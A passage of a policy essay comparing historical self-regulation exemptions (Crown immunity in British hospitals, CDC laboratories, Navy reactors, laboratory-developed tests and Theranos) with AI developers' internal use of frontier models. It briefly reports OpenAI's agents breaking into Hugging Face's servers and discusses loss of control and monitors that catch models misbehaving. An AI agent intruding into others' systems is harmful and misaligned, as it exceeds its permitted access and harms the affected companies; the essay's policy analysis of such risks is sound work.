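The new law took effect on 7 February 1987. By July a minister knew of several health authorities that had changed their spending priorities and building programmes in response (Hansard, 1987). For years, official guidance had been to act as if they had no immunity, so authorities that followed it would have had little to change. The changes are good evidence that the law affected managers' decisions, but not that fewer patients fell ill. Wakefield had already introduced unannounced inspections and started to replace the kitchen by March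 1986, while the immunity was still in place (Hansard, 13 March 1986).

The *National Health Service and Community Care Act 1990* removed the rest of the health service's Crown immunity from April 1991.

### Censure in place of prosecution

Prisons, the armed forces and government departments kept their immunity from prosecution under safety law. HSE can instead summon a Crown employer to a hearing and censure it. A censure carries no fine, but it records that without immunity the case would have gone to court with a realistic prospect of conviction. HSE lists 46 censures between May 1999 and October 2024, more than half of them against the Ministry of Defence. Individual Crown employees can still face prosecution.

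Public bodies with and without immunity can face very different penalties. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, notes that Hampshire County Council, which has no immunity, was fined £1.4 million in 2019 over safety breaches that led to a small child's life-changing injuries. When a child fell through a glass floor at Yarmouth Castle in 2011 and suffered a major injury, the public body in charge received a censure.

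HSE has even censured itself, after hydrogen escaped from a test vessel at its own laboratory in 2016 and burned a worker's hands, face and neck. Health and Safety Matters' *HSE issued with Crown Censure over worker injury* reports that HSE accepted it "did not meet the standards we expect of others".

The most recent campaign against the immunity concerns Scottish prisons. In 2022 prosecutors found that a safety breach at a young offenders' institution had "materially contributed" to the deaths of Katie Allan, who was 21, and William Brown, who was 16, but could not bring a case. The head of the prison service has since agreed that its immunity should end, according to BBC News' *Prison service boss says it should lose prosecution immunity*. A bill to end the immunity for prisons went before the UK Parliament in the 2024–26 session.

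In 2013 HSE censured a government animal-disease agency whose laboratory in Devon had failed for more than two years to kill the bacteria in samples before sending them to another site. Workers at the receiving site handled the samples without enough protection because they believed they were harmless. Staff had raised concerns, but managers had failed to act. The following year, an American government laboratory also passed on samples of a dangerous germ without making sure it was dead.

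### A regulator with its own laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, studies dangerous germs and also helps decide which other laboratories may do so. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that keeps a listed pathogen, such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, must register, pass an inspection and renew its registration every three years. Congress ordered the first controls in 1996, after someone obtained plague bacteria by mail order, but these covered only transfers between laboratories. It extended them to keeping and using the germs after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

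CDC oversees laboratory work with germs that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees work with those that threaten animals and plants. A laboratory that works with anthrax, which threatens people and animals, can register with either agency. At the end of 2016, 238 of the 276 registered laboratories were registered with CDC, according to GAO.

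CDC's own laboratories had to follow these rules too, so the agency was policing itself under rules it had helped to write. By June 2014 at the latest, APHIS was investigating accidents at CDC. The Center for Public Integrity (2017), a journalism organisation, therefore overstated the problem when it wrote that agencies such as CDC judged the safety of their own work "without any independent oversight". But APHIS was also CDC's partner in running the programme, and it belonged to a department with laboratories of its own.

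The programme had sometimes punished CDC without the public knowing. CDC had refused to confirm that any of its own laboratories had faced enforcement. In 2016, after USA Today won a freedom-of-information appeal, CDC disclosed that its laboratories had been referred for enforcement six times. One had lost its registration from 2007 to 2010. The Verge's *CDC labs repeatedly violated bioterror pathogen safety guidelines*, which summarises the newspaper's findings, reports that only five laboratories in the country had received that penalty since 2003.

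### Anthrax and bird flu in 2014

On 5 June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta began testing a faster way to identify anthrax. They treated live bacteria to kill them, saw no growth on a test plate the next day and sent samples to other CDC laboratories that had less protection. On 13 June, a scientist noticed that bacteria had grown on the plate. Staff were collecting the old plates for disposal at the time, according to EHS Today's *CDC Staffers Possibly Exposed to Anthrax Because of Safety Lapses*.

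CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, but by 30 June it had concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody fell ill, and later experiments suggested that the samples had probably been harmless when they left the laboratory. The public learned of the accident on 19 June, six days after its discovery, when the Associated Press reported CDC's announcement (Marchione, 2014, *US probes lab workers' possible anthrax exposure*).

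The main cause was that no senior scientist had reviewed and approved a written plan for the experiment. The staff used an unapproved method to kill the bacteria and did not confirm that it had worked. They also used a dangerous strain when, according to the CDC's internal report (2014), a harmless one would have been suitable.

News of the accident with flu samples took much longer to reach the people in charge. A CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1, a far more dangerous one, and in March 2014 sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture research laboratory. The receiving laboratory discovered the mistake in May and told the CDC laboratory, but CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, didn't hear about it until July. Nobody was exposed, because the receiving laboratory had strong protections. CDC says it later gave staff more training on which incidents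 they had to report.

Frieden described both accidents to a House subcommittee that July. He said that in 2006 the same anthrax laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories, and another part of CDC had shipped live botulism bacteria. CDC had dealt with each accident separately. In his written testimony, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, he admitted that CDC had not effectively addressed "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety".

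### What the reviews changed

CDC closed the anthrax laboratory on 16 June. APHIS investigated for two weeks, and on 8 July it barred the laboratory from reopening until it had made the corrections APHIS required. On 11 July Frieden stopped all transfers of biological material out of CDC's high-security laboratories until each laboratory had passed a review. He also promised to put one office in charge of laboratory safety across CDC and to appoint a committee of outside advisers.

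In 2015, CDC reviewed its own inspection division. It found that laboratories had no standard way to identify their riskiest work, and it recommended faster inspection reports (CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*). In 2016, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* recommended changing laboratories' accident report forms to help show how often laboratories failed to kill germs they meant to kill.

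In 2017, the health department's inspector general found that CDC had generally met its inspection goals for the Federal Select Agent Program from 2013 to 2015 (HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017)). A GAO audit the same year found that the programme did not fully meet its standards for effective oversight, partly because it was not independent of all the laboratories it inspected. APHIS had inspected its own laboratories or others in its department on at least three occasions, according to Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). Both audits can be right, because an agency can inspect on schedule and still have a reason to be lenient with its colleagues.

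### Did outsiders find what insiders had missed?

In the hospitals, outside inspectors found the danger years before anyone died at Stanley Royd, and the district's own medical officer had also condemned the kitchens. The inspectors were independent and knew their subject, but they had no way to make managers act until the 1986 Act gave them one.

A CDC employee noticed the anthrax growth while the laboratory was clearing up, and the laboratory that received CDC's flu samples discovered the contamination, much as Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Inspections revealed neither accident, and APHIS arrived only after CDC had reported the anthrax accident. The APHIS investigation mattered mainly because CDC could no longer decide alone when the anthrax laboratory was safe to reopen.

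This record is bound to make inspection look worse than it is, because there is no inquiry into an accident that an inspector prevented. Still, a skipped step in an experiment is harder for an inspector to detect than a dirty kitchen, which is usually still dirty on the day of the visit. The skipped step may leave no trace, and the inspector may learn of it only if the laboratory keeps good records and hands them over.

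CDC also had this problem as an outside inspector. Over three years, its inspectors found many faults at a biodefence laboratory at Texas A&M University, including poorly guarded germs and staff with unauthorised access. But during their 2006 visit, nobody at the university told them that an employee who had been exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium on the programme's list, was at home sick. According to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*, an activist group, the Sunshine Project, exposed the case.

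## When has a separate regime for in-house work survived?

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a licence from the civilian regulator, and neither Congress nor the courts have ended the exemption. American medical laboratories can use tests they design themselves without the approval a manufacturer needs to sell a test, and in 2025 a federal court blocked an attempt to change this. The Navy's record is the best evidence that an exempt institution can be safe, though the laboratories' record is more mixed.

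### The Navy's reactors

Commercial reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the Atomic Energy Act exempts military ones. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, writes the safety standards for the Navy's reactors and checks that crews, shipyards and laboratories follow them. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which also owned the polluted weapons plants.

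By December 2024 the programme was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year), according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). The U.S. Government's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, written when the total was about 5,700, states that there had never been a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life.

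That is a very good record, but it can't show that accidents are impossible. If the true rate were one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the programme would have had about a 5% chance of having no accidents so far. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. American commercial reactors, which do have an outside licensor, have had one major accident in several thousand reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The difference between none and one is too small to show which regime is safer. Naval reactors also operate under less demanding conditions in some ways. The largest have less than a fifth of the power of a big commercial reactor, and those on aircraft carriers run at less than 15% of full power on average.

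Radiation doses are better evidence, because every worker's dose is measured every year. According to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), the programme limited each person to 5 rem a year from 1967. The equivalent federal limit did not take effect until 1994. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. These are the programme's own figures, but GAO spent 14 months examining its laboratories and concluded in 1991 that they were measuring and reporting doses accurately.

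### How the programme polices itself

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for more than 33 years. When he left in 1982, a presidential order preserved much of what he had built, and Congress later wrote the order into law. One director is responsible for every naval reactor from its design to its disposal. The director serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American military, according to NASA (2003), which studied the programme as a possible model for human spaceflight. A long term gives the director more reason to worry about shortcuts that will cause trouble years later.

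The director also chooses the people. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the current director told a Senate subcommittee that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates. New operators spend about six months in the classroom and another six on a working reactor, and must qualify again when they join a ship. Engineers at headquarters also go through reactor training, and in 2003 even the head of public communications had a technical qualification.

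The fleet tells a submarine's captain where to go and what to do there, but Naval Reactors sets the rules for running and maintaining the reactor. Neither the captain nor a fleet commander can relax those rules to save time. Captains also write directly to the director of Naval Reactors at least once a quarter, and the programme keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories.

Inside the programme there is much less separation. The same headquarters manages reactor designs, budgets, schedules and safety. In 2003 its safety section was one of about 25 and had no special veto. Engineers who disagreed with a decision had to put their dissent in writing, and the director settled the dispute. According to NASA's account, this may have worked partly because the main contractors received a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses, so they had less to gain by rushing.

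NASA had separate safety offices, but the arrangement failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew, found that those offices depended for money on the programmes they were meant to check. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. It called for an independent safety function with the power to stop a launch. A safety office therefore needs independent funding and authority, and an organisation's description of its own culture is weak evidence of how it behaves.

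Naval Reactors has a better answer to that last problem than most organisations, because it requires crews and laboratories to report small faults. Even a blown fuse or a loose wire can lead to a written report, which headquarters engineers review and the director receives. GAO read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 such reports from the programme's land-based reactors in 1991 and found that most described insignificant events. That is encouraging, because an organisation that hides its mistakes is unlikely to file thousands of reports about minor faults. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson write that the programme widened its definition of an "incident" to include smaller faults as performance improved. This keeps people reporting, but it also means nobody can judge safety over time by counting incidents.

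Finally, the NRC and its expert advisory committee review the safety analysis for each new type of naval reactor from outside the programme. A presentation by Naval Reactors lists a review of the Virginia class of submarines in 2002. The NRC can criticise a design but cannot refuse it a licence, so its role resembles that of the safety board for the weapons plants. Naval Reactors' contractors also track faults that the NRC finds in commercial equipment, and replace or fix the same parts on naval reactors.

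### Evidence against the Navy's record

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from the programme itself. A representative of Naval Reactors helped write NASA's description of it and check its accuracy, so the study was closer to an exchange of good practice than an audit. Some outside checks have also lapsed. The Environmental Protection Agency used to survey harbours for radioactivity, and its results agreed with the Navy's, but its latest reports date from 2005, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). Some states still do their own monitoring, and since 1964 Japan has taken samples in the ports that American nuclear ships visit.

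The claim of "no reactor accident" is also narrower than it sounds. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968. According to the Navy's inquiry into the Thresher, the most likely explanation was that a pipe failed and let in seawater, and the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. Because a shutdown protects the reactor, it does not count as a reactor accident, even though 129 people died on the Thresher. The Navy afterwards changed its procedures so crews could restore power faster.

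The most damaging evidence is that senior sailors at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, shared the answers to an exam they had to pass to supervise work on the training reactors. The Navy discovered the cheating in 2014, when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. The Associated Press reported that August that the cheating had gone undetected for at least seven years and that the Navy was expelling at least 34 people.

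Records aboard ship have been unreliable too. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water and forged the results. Neither case led to a reactor accident, but a programme with no outside licensor depends heavily on qualified operators and honest records. The programme's many layers of audit failed for years to detect the problem in Charleston, which came to light when a sailor reported it.

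The exemption itself explains little about the Navy's success, because other exempt reactors did worse. SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, also had no civilian licence. In January 1961 an operator pulled one of its control rods too far out, and the reactor exploded, killing all three men on duty. Naval Reactors now teaches its staff about the accident, along with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It had run its Challenger seminar 143 times by 2003.

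### Medical tests that never leave the laboratory

A company that sells a blood-test kit to hospitals generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A laboratory has usually not needed permission for a similar test that it designs itself and runs only on its own premises, known as a laboratory-developed test. The laboratory receives patients' samples and sends out results, but doesn't supply the test to anyone else. Of the cases here, this one is structurally closest to AI models, because the rules for the same technology depend on whether its maker sells it or uses it in-house.

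A regulator, not the laboratories themselves, granted the exemption. Congress gave the FDA wide powers over medical devices in 1976. The agency held that these powers covered laboratory-developed tests but chose not to enforce most of the rules against them, a policy it called "enforcement discretion".

The FDA had sensible reasons. In the 1970s most of these tests were simple, and a hospital laboratory typically made them in small numbers for local patients, whose doctors could ask about an odd result in person. A test for a rare disease might serve a few dozen people a year, too few to pay for a formal application. Laboratories could also improve a test quickly in response to new research.

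In-house laboratory tests were still regulated. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed laboratories that were rushing through cervical smears and missing cancers, and the next year Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Under CLIA, federal officials or bodies they approve inspect laboratories about every two years, check staff qualifications and require laboratories to regularly analyze samples whose contents they don't know. The inspectors mainly check whether a laboratory runs its tests competently. Unlike the FDA when it reviews a test kit, they do not require proof, before a new test is used on patients, that its results show what the laboratory claims about a patient's health.

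This lighter regime seems to have worked well for many tests. In 2018 Annette Kim and colleagues compared nearly 7,000 results from laboratories that had tested identical samples for three cancer genes. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved ones were both more than 97% accurate. The laboratories knew they were being assessed, and the genes were well understood, so the comparison is weaker evidence about new or obscure tests.

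The pandemic produced evidence for both sides. In February 2020 the emergency rules required laboratories to get FDA authorisation for their own coronavirus tests, just as the government's test kit was failing. Laboratories that were ready to start testing had to wait for weeks, until the FDA let them begin on 29 February while it considered their applications. Later that year two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reported that the agency's review had found problems with the test's design or the evidence for its accuracy in 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories.

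### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run many different tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. From 2013 it collected blood at Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona, and analysed it in its own laboratories. Because it never sold its testing machine, it could offer the results to the public without first showing the FDA that the machine worked.

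Theranos used its own machine for only a small share of its tests and ran the others on commercial equipment, some of which it had modified to take tiny samples. Former employees said the results were often unreliable. One woman later testified that a Theranos test had indicated she was miscarrying when her pregnancy was healthy.

John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who investigated Theranos, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) an inspector's visit to the company's main laboratory in late 2013. The inspector saw the part with the commercial equipment and found fairly minor problems. The company's own machines were in another room, which managers had told staff not to enter or leave during the visit.

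Employees and a journalist uncovered the problem. Tyler Shultz, an employee, complained to New York State's laboratory regulator in 2014 about how the company checked the accuracy of its tests. Erika Cheung, a former employee, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015. The company's former laboratory director and other ex-employees talked to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared that October. Inspectors went back that autumn and this time found that patients were in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos threw out two years of results from its own machine. In July 2016 the federal regulator revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

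Laboratories that opposed FDA regulation pointed out that Theranos had broken the existing rules and that the existing regulator had shut its laboratory. But the regulator acted only after more than 175,000 people in Arizona alone had bought the tests. An FDA review would have required evidence about each test before patients used it. A company willing to mislead inspectors might have misled the FDA too, but it would have had to fake data for many separate tests. The FDA examined part of the system in 2015, when it cleared one test, for a herpes virus, and separately found that the company's tiny blood-collection tube was an unapproved medical device.

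### The 2024 rule and the court

By then the typical laboratory-developed test had changed. Large companies were receiving samples by post from across the country and using complex genetic tests to screen pregnancies or choose cancer drugs. The FDA proposed to end most of the exemption in 2014 and shelved the plan after the 2016 election. A bill to create a new system for all diagnostic tests failed in 2022.

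In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would phase out the exemption over four years, beginning with duties such as reporting harmful errors and ending with review before use. The agency estimated that the rule would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at about 1,200 laboratories. It planned to spare most tests already in use from review, along with new tests that New York State had approved. New York had long reviewed many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories could use them on samples from the state, so such review was clearly possible.

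Two trade and professional associations sued. On 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first stage was due to begin, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that the FDA's powers cover physical products, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform. He reasoned that Congress had dealt with laboratories separately when it passed CLIA. He also counted it against the FDA that the agency had not publicly claimed authority over these tests until 1992.

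The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations. Laboratories remained subject to CLIA and, for samples from New York, to the state's own reviews. The FDA had for decades chosen not to regulate laboratories' in-house tests. Judge Jordan concluded that it had never had the power to do so and that only Congress could grant it.

### When a separate regime works

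The Navy's separate regime isn't lenient. Its annual dose limit was stricter than the federal one for 27 years. The laboratories' regime required them to answer fewer questions than the FDA's did, and it left out the ones Theranos could not have answered honestly. Exempting an institution from a regulator is much safer when its own rules still cover the same dangers.

It also matters who suffers from a failure and who can see it. A submarine's crew lives a few metres from the reactor. A serious accident would be hard to hide, and the Navy could lose access to many of the more than 150 foreign ports that admit its nuclear ships. So the people who run the reactors have strong reasons to be careful even when no inspector is present. A patient usually cannot tell that a blood result is wrong, so a laboratory can sell a bad test for years.

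An exemption for a whole industry has to be safe even when its least honest member uses it. The Navy's exemption covers only one organisation, which builds variations on a single type of reactor and whose director can dismiss anyone who cuts corners. The FDA's exemption covered about 1,200 laboratories. Most may have been as careful as the ones in Kim's study, but Theranos had the same freedom as the best hospital laboratory.

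Even the Navy needs people who will report what the auditors miss, as the sailor in Charleston did. Its system is also expensive, because it trains each operator for about a year and employs hundreds of engineers at headquarters to read reports about minor faults. A company that wanted the Navy's exemption without paying for such a system would be asking for an exemption closer to the one Theranos had.

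When a separate regime fails, it harms people who didn't know they were relying on it. Walgreens customers could hardly have known that the FDA had not reviewed the machine that produced their test results. The exemption may also be hard to withdraw. By the time the FDA tried, laboratories had built a large business on it, and the agency's decades of inaction had become an argument against its power to act.

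## What ended these exemptions, and how far does the record apply to AI?

In five of the six cases in the preceding sections, institutions lost at least some of their freedom to police themselves. Only the Navy kept its full exemption, though American medical laboratories kept most of theirs. The years in the table run from the earliest clear warning, or for CDC from an earlier accident of the same kind, so a different starting point would change the figures.

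| Who was exempt | Reason given | What exposed the problem | What forced the change | Years from warning to change | What replaced the exemption | What stayed exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress, from employment law | Separation of powers | Complaints by staff and some members | Scandals and the 1994 election | 16 (1979–1995) | Largely the same standards, with an enforcer inside the legislative branch | Freedom-of-information law; safety fines |
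| US nuclear weapons plants, from outside regulation | Military secrecy | Lost mercury, leaking drums, an FBI raid | A lawsuit, then Congress | 7 to an advisory board (1981–1988); 11 to fines (1981–1992) | Ordinary waste law; an advisory board for nuclear safety | Nuclear licensing and most worker-safety inspection |
| British state hospitals, from hygiene and safety enforcement | The Crown's traditional immunity | Inspectors' surveys, then 19 deaths | Press coverage and Parliament | 10 (1977–1987) | Ordinary law and ordinary inspectors | Prisons, armed forces and government departments, from safety prosecutions |
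| CDC's laboratories, under a programme CDC helped to run | No formal exemption | Accidents with anthrax and bird flu | The accidents, the press and Congress | 8 (2006–2014) | Another agency's approval to reopen one laboratory; a central safety office | CDC's role in the programme |
| US Navy reactors, from civilian licensing | Military use | Exam cheating, but no reactor accident | Nothing | No change | The Navy's own strict rules continue | Licensing |
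| US medical laboratories, from review of in-house tests | Simple tests for local patients | Missed cancers, later Theranos | A newspaper investigation; a court blocked the later rule | 1 to stronger inspections (1987–1988); review never came | Inspection of laboratories | Federal review of most tests before use |

### Pressure from outside

Outsiders pushed for the change in all five cases where institutions lost some or all of their exemption. Journalists did so more often than the table shows. Deer reported, for example, that the public inquiry into the deaths at Stanley Royd followed a Sunday Times investigation. The CDC comes closest to an exception because it closed its own anthrax laboratory, though only after the accident.

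In the 1990s one institution, the Department of Energy under Secretary Hazel O'Leary, voluntarily tried to put itself under outside safety regulators. DiNunno (2002) notes in *Regulation of Nuclear Safety of DOE Nuclear Facilities* that none of O'Leary's four successors followed the plan through. DiNunno, a former member of the nuclear safety board, opposed the plan and welcomed the result. The precedent is discouraging for anyone relying on an AI company's promises, because the commitment depended on one leader staying in office.

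Outsiders often relied on insiders to report problems, and insiders had reasons to keep quiet. The Heritage Foundation cites a 1993 Washington Post survey on sexual harassment in which 93% of the congressional employees surveyed said they would be reluctant to file a claim against a member of Congress, and 83% said they would fear being fired for reporting harassment.

This pattern may be weaker than it looks, because an institution that quietly gives up an exemption causes no scandal and is therefore less likely to appear in a collection like this one.

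### Years of known problems

Secrecy clearly delayed change at the weapons plants, and it hid CDC's record of enforcement cases. But it explains little of the delay elsewhere. Anyone could see from the statutes that Congress had exempted itself. In Britain, the Health and Safety Commission recommended in 1977 that the government end Crown immunity, as an MP reminded Parliament in 1986 (Hansard). Inspectors went back to the worst hospital kitchens in 1978 and found 45 that they would still have prosecuted but for the immunity. When MPs complained in 1985, a Conservative minister, whose party had been in office for six years, blamed the previous Labour government for doing nothing between 1977 and 1979 (Hansard (1985)).

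Even at the weapons plants, the warnings were public well before the reforms. Congress asked GAO, its audit agency, whether an outside regulator would be better, and GAO published its answer in August 1981 as *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*. The contractors responsible for safety also had to meet production targets, so safety competed with output. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the civilian nuclear regulator to review the plants' safety, and it called for outside reviews again in 1986. Congress created the safety board, a weaker body, two years later. By then the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, neither of them a weapons plant, had damaged public trust, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

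In October 1985 a British minister argued for waiting, telling the House of Lords that prosecution would come "after the event", whereas the government wanted to prevent outbreaks (Hansard). Prosecution does come afterwards, but inspectors with legal powers can also order repairs before anyone falls ill.

This record is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would be enough for AI. A warning in one of the confidential summaries California receives could go unaddressed for years, as GAO's warning to Congress did.

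### Ordinary rules for ordinary hazards

Adapted regimes with their own overseers were common but not universal. Congress created a special enforcement office for its own workplaces and an advisory board for nuclear safety at the weapons plants. But hospital kitchens came under the same law and inspectors as restaurants, and the weapons plants' hazardous waste came under ordinary waste law. The difference seems to be how unusual the work was. Inspectors already knew what to look for in a hospital kitchen because it works much like any other large kitchen, while few people outside the Energy Department knew how to judge the safety of dismantling a warhead.

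Internal use of AI poses both kinds of hazard. Computer-crime investigators already understand the damage an agent does when it breaks into another company's servers, but no existing inspectorate was set up to check the use of a model to help train its successor.

Adapted regimes also tended to leave out the most sensitive work. When Congress created the safety board in 1988, it excluded Pantex, where workers assemble nuclear weapons. Three years later, GAO reported in *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* that the plant had one of the highest injury and illness rates in the weapons complex. The 1995 law on congressional workplaces also withheld union rights from the staff who worked most closely with members.

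### A right of access that stopped working

In British hospitals, enforcement mattered more than the wording of the rules. Official guidance had long been that hospitals should meet the hygiene standards, but inspectors could enforce them only after the 1987 change.

The nuclear safety board is the reverse case, with a strong legal right of access but no power to enforce it. After an earlier dispute, the board and the Energy Department signed an agreement in 2022 on the details of access. Lee (2026), the board's only remaining member, told Congress in July that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of the year, and called the access problems the most significant in the board's history. Officials withdrew the board staff's longstanding access to meetings and reports, describing some of the material as "pre-decisional" and some as outside the board's remit.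 The access problems kept the board from reviewing the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at Pantex.

The board, which needs three of its five seats filled for a quorum, was also running out of members. The 2019 act that confirmed its access to information also stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, and the White House has not nominated enough replacements, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The association, an advocacy group, believes the government is weakening safety oversight as it tries to increase weapons production. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board was excluded from information about the Nevada site.

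There is a good case that advice worked for a long time. Lee says the department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) credits the board and stronger internal oversight with improving safety, and DiNunno argued in 2002 that the improvement had continued without a licensing regulator. Congress's own workplace inspectors also could not issue fines, but they helped end the practice of chaining the Capitol's outside doors at night, which could have trapped cleaners in a fire (Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make* (2025)).

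Advisers can therefore do a lot while the institution wants their help, but less when it is in a hurry. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies by invitation have the same weakness, because a company is most likely to resent them when they could delay an important model.

### How other industries handle products before sale

In Apollo Research's 2025 review, Stix and colleagues examined what governments require of organisations that handle dangerous products not yet on sale. They looked at seven fields, including experimental aircraft and new drugs, and concentrated on three in which harm from an accident could spread quickly and be hard to reverse. All their detailed examples are American.

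A laboratory must register with a programme that CDC helps run before it can possess listed germs or toxins, even if it never sells anything. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents, and the Attorney General assesses the security risk. The requirement covers companies, universities and government agencies.

The rules for new chemicals become stricter as more people are exposed. A company that makes small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own staff. To test-market the chemical with a limited number of customers, it must first show the EPA that doing so poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity it will make and how many people could be exposed. Wider commercial use requires the standard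 notice to the EPA.

Pesticides fall between the two. A manufacturer needs an experimental permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and the EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are inadequate.

These examples show that a government can regulate private companies' work before sale without banning research. Stix and colleagues selected industries where such oversight exists, so the examples do not show that governments usually do this. In-house medical tests would have been a counterexample. The review also did not measure how many accidents the rules prevent, and the select-agent rules did not stop CDC's laboratory from mishandling anthrax.

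The chemical rules would be difficult to copy for AI. A small quantity of a chemical can harm only a limited number of people, but a company can run thousands of copies of one model. An agent that improves training code is doing research and commercial work at once. Kwon and Casper add that when a system can call on other systems, change their code and start training runs, no single check covers the combined risk.

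A rule based on possession would avoid the argument over what counts as use. Regulators can list a pathogen such as Ebola by name, but a new model's dangers have to be discovered by testing. The rule would therefore need to let developers possess a model without permission while they test whether it requires permission.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The term "self-exemption" best fits AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks, since developers do not write the laws that bind them. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under a purely voluntary framework, the company chooses the danger thresholds, tests its own model and decides what to do about the results. The same paper cites researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that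 companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. GAO found much the same conflict at the weapons plants in 1981. Where a law covers release but not internal use, though, legislators left the gap, so the closest parallel is the FDA's decision not to review laboratories' in-house tests.

Private ownership makes AI developers easier to regulate in some ways. OpenAI cannot claim sovereign immunity, and its owners, not taxpayers, would bear the cost of a fine. Developers can still argue that they need secrecy, but Britain and France have let outside regulators into parts of their nuclear weapons research.

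The six cases cannot show how often self-regulation fails, because most were chosen partly because it had failed. Other researchers draw more hopeful lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, describes the literature on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. But much of that literature is about civilian nuclear power, where private operators needed licences from the start. The weapons plants are a closer match for companies already using powerful models internally without a licence.

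Some AI harms might also be harder to correct than the harms from these earlier exemptions. Rocky Flats could be cleaned up, but it took until 2005, and the deaths at Stanley Royd, though irreversible, were confined to one hospital. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. By that standard, even a thorough annual audit could come too late. Harm that is harder to correct is still a forecast, since the companies hit by the 2026 break-ins recovered. But if the forecast is right, waiting for a disaster to force reform, as Britain did with hospital kitchens, would be a much worse strategy for AI.

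Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February 2026 and Model 4 in late September. Model 4 scored about 18 points higher on the company's index, more than twice the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Even the fastest reform in the table, the laboratory law that followed reports of missed cancers, took longer than the seven months between the two models.

Lawmakers have also moved sooner on AI than they did in the older cases. California's law took effect six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas Congress did not give the weapons plants a safety board until decades after the pollution began. But California's law relies mainly on company plans and reports, and the hospital case suggests that even plentiful reports are not enough.

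## Is a model too dangerous to release also too dangerous to use in-house?

The answer depends on why the model is dangerous. A company that keeps a model to itself removes most of the risk that strangers will use it to make weapons. But keeping it in-house can increase the risk that the model will do something harmful unprompted, because staff often give it wider permissions and more important work than customers do.

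In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the distinction between internal use and public release for models that help build their successors. Patel was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model may do such work. Patel wants the public to have the model during that period.

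### Patel's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A company should not let a model build its successor until it has solved a certain set of safety problems, such as making the model honest and building monitors that catch it misbehaving.
2. The problems a company must solve before it can safely release a model are a subset of that set.
3. So a company that cannot yet safely release a model has not solved every problem in the set.
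4. It should therefore not let that model build its successor.
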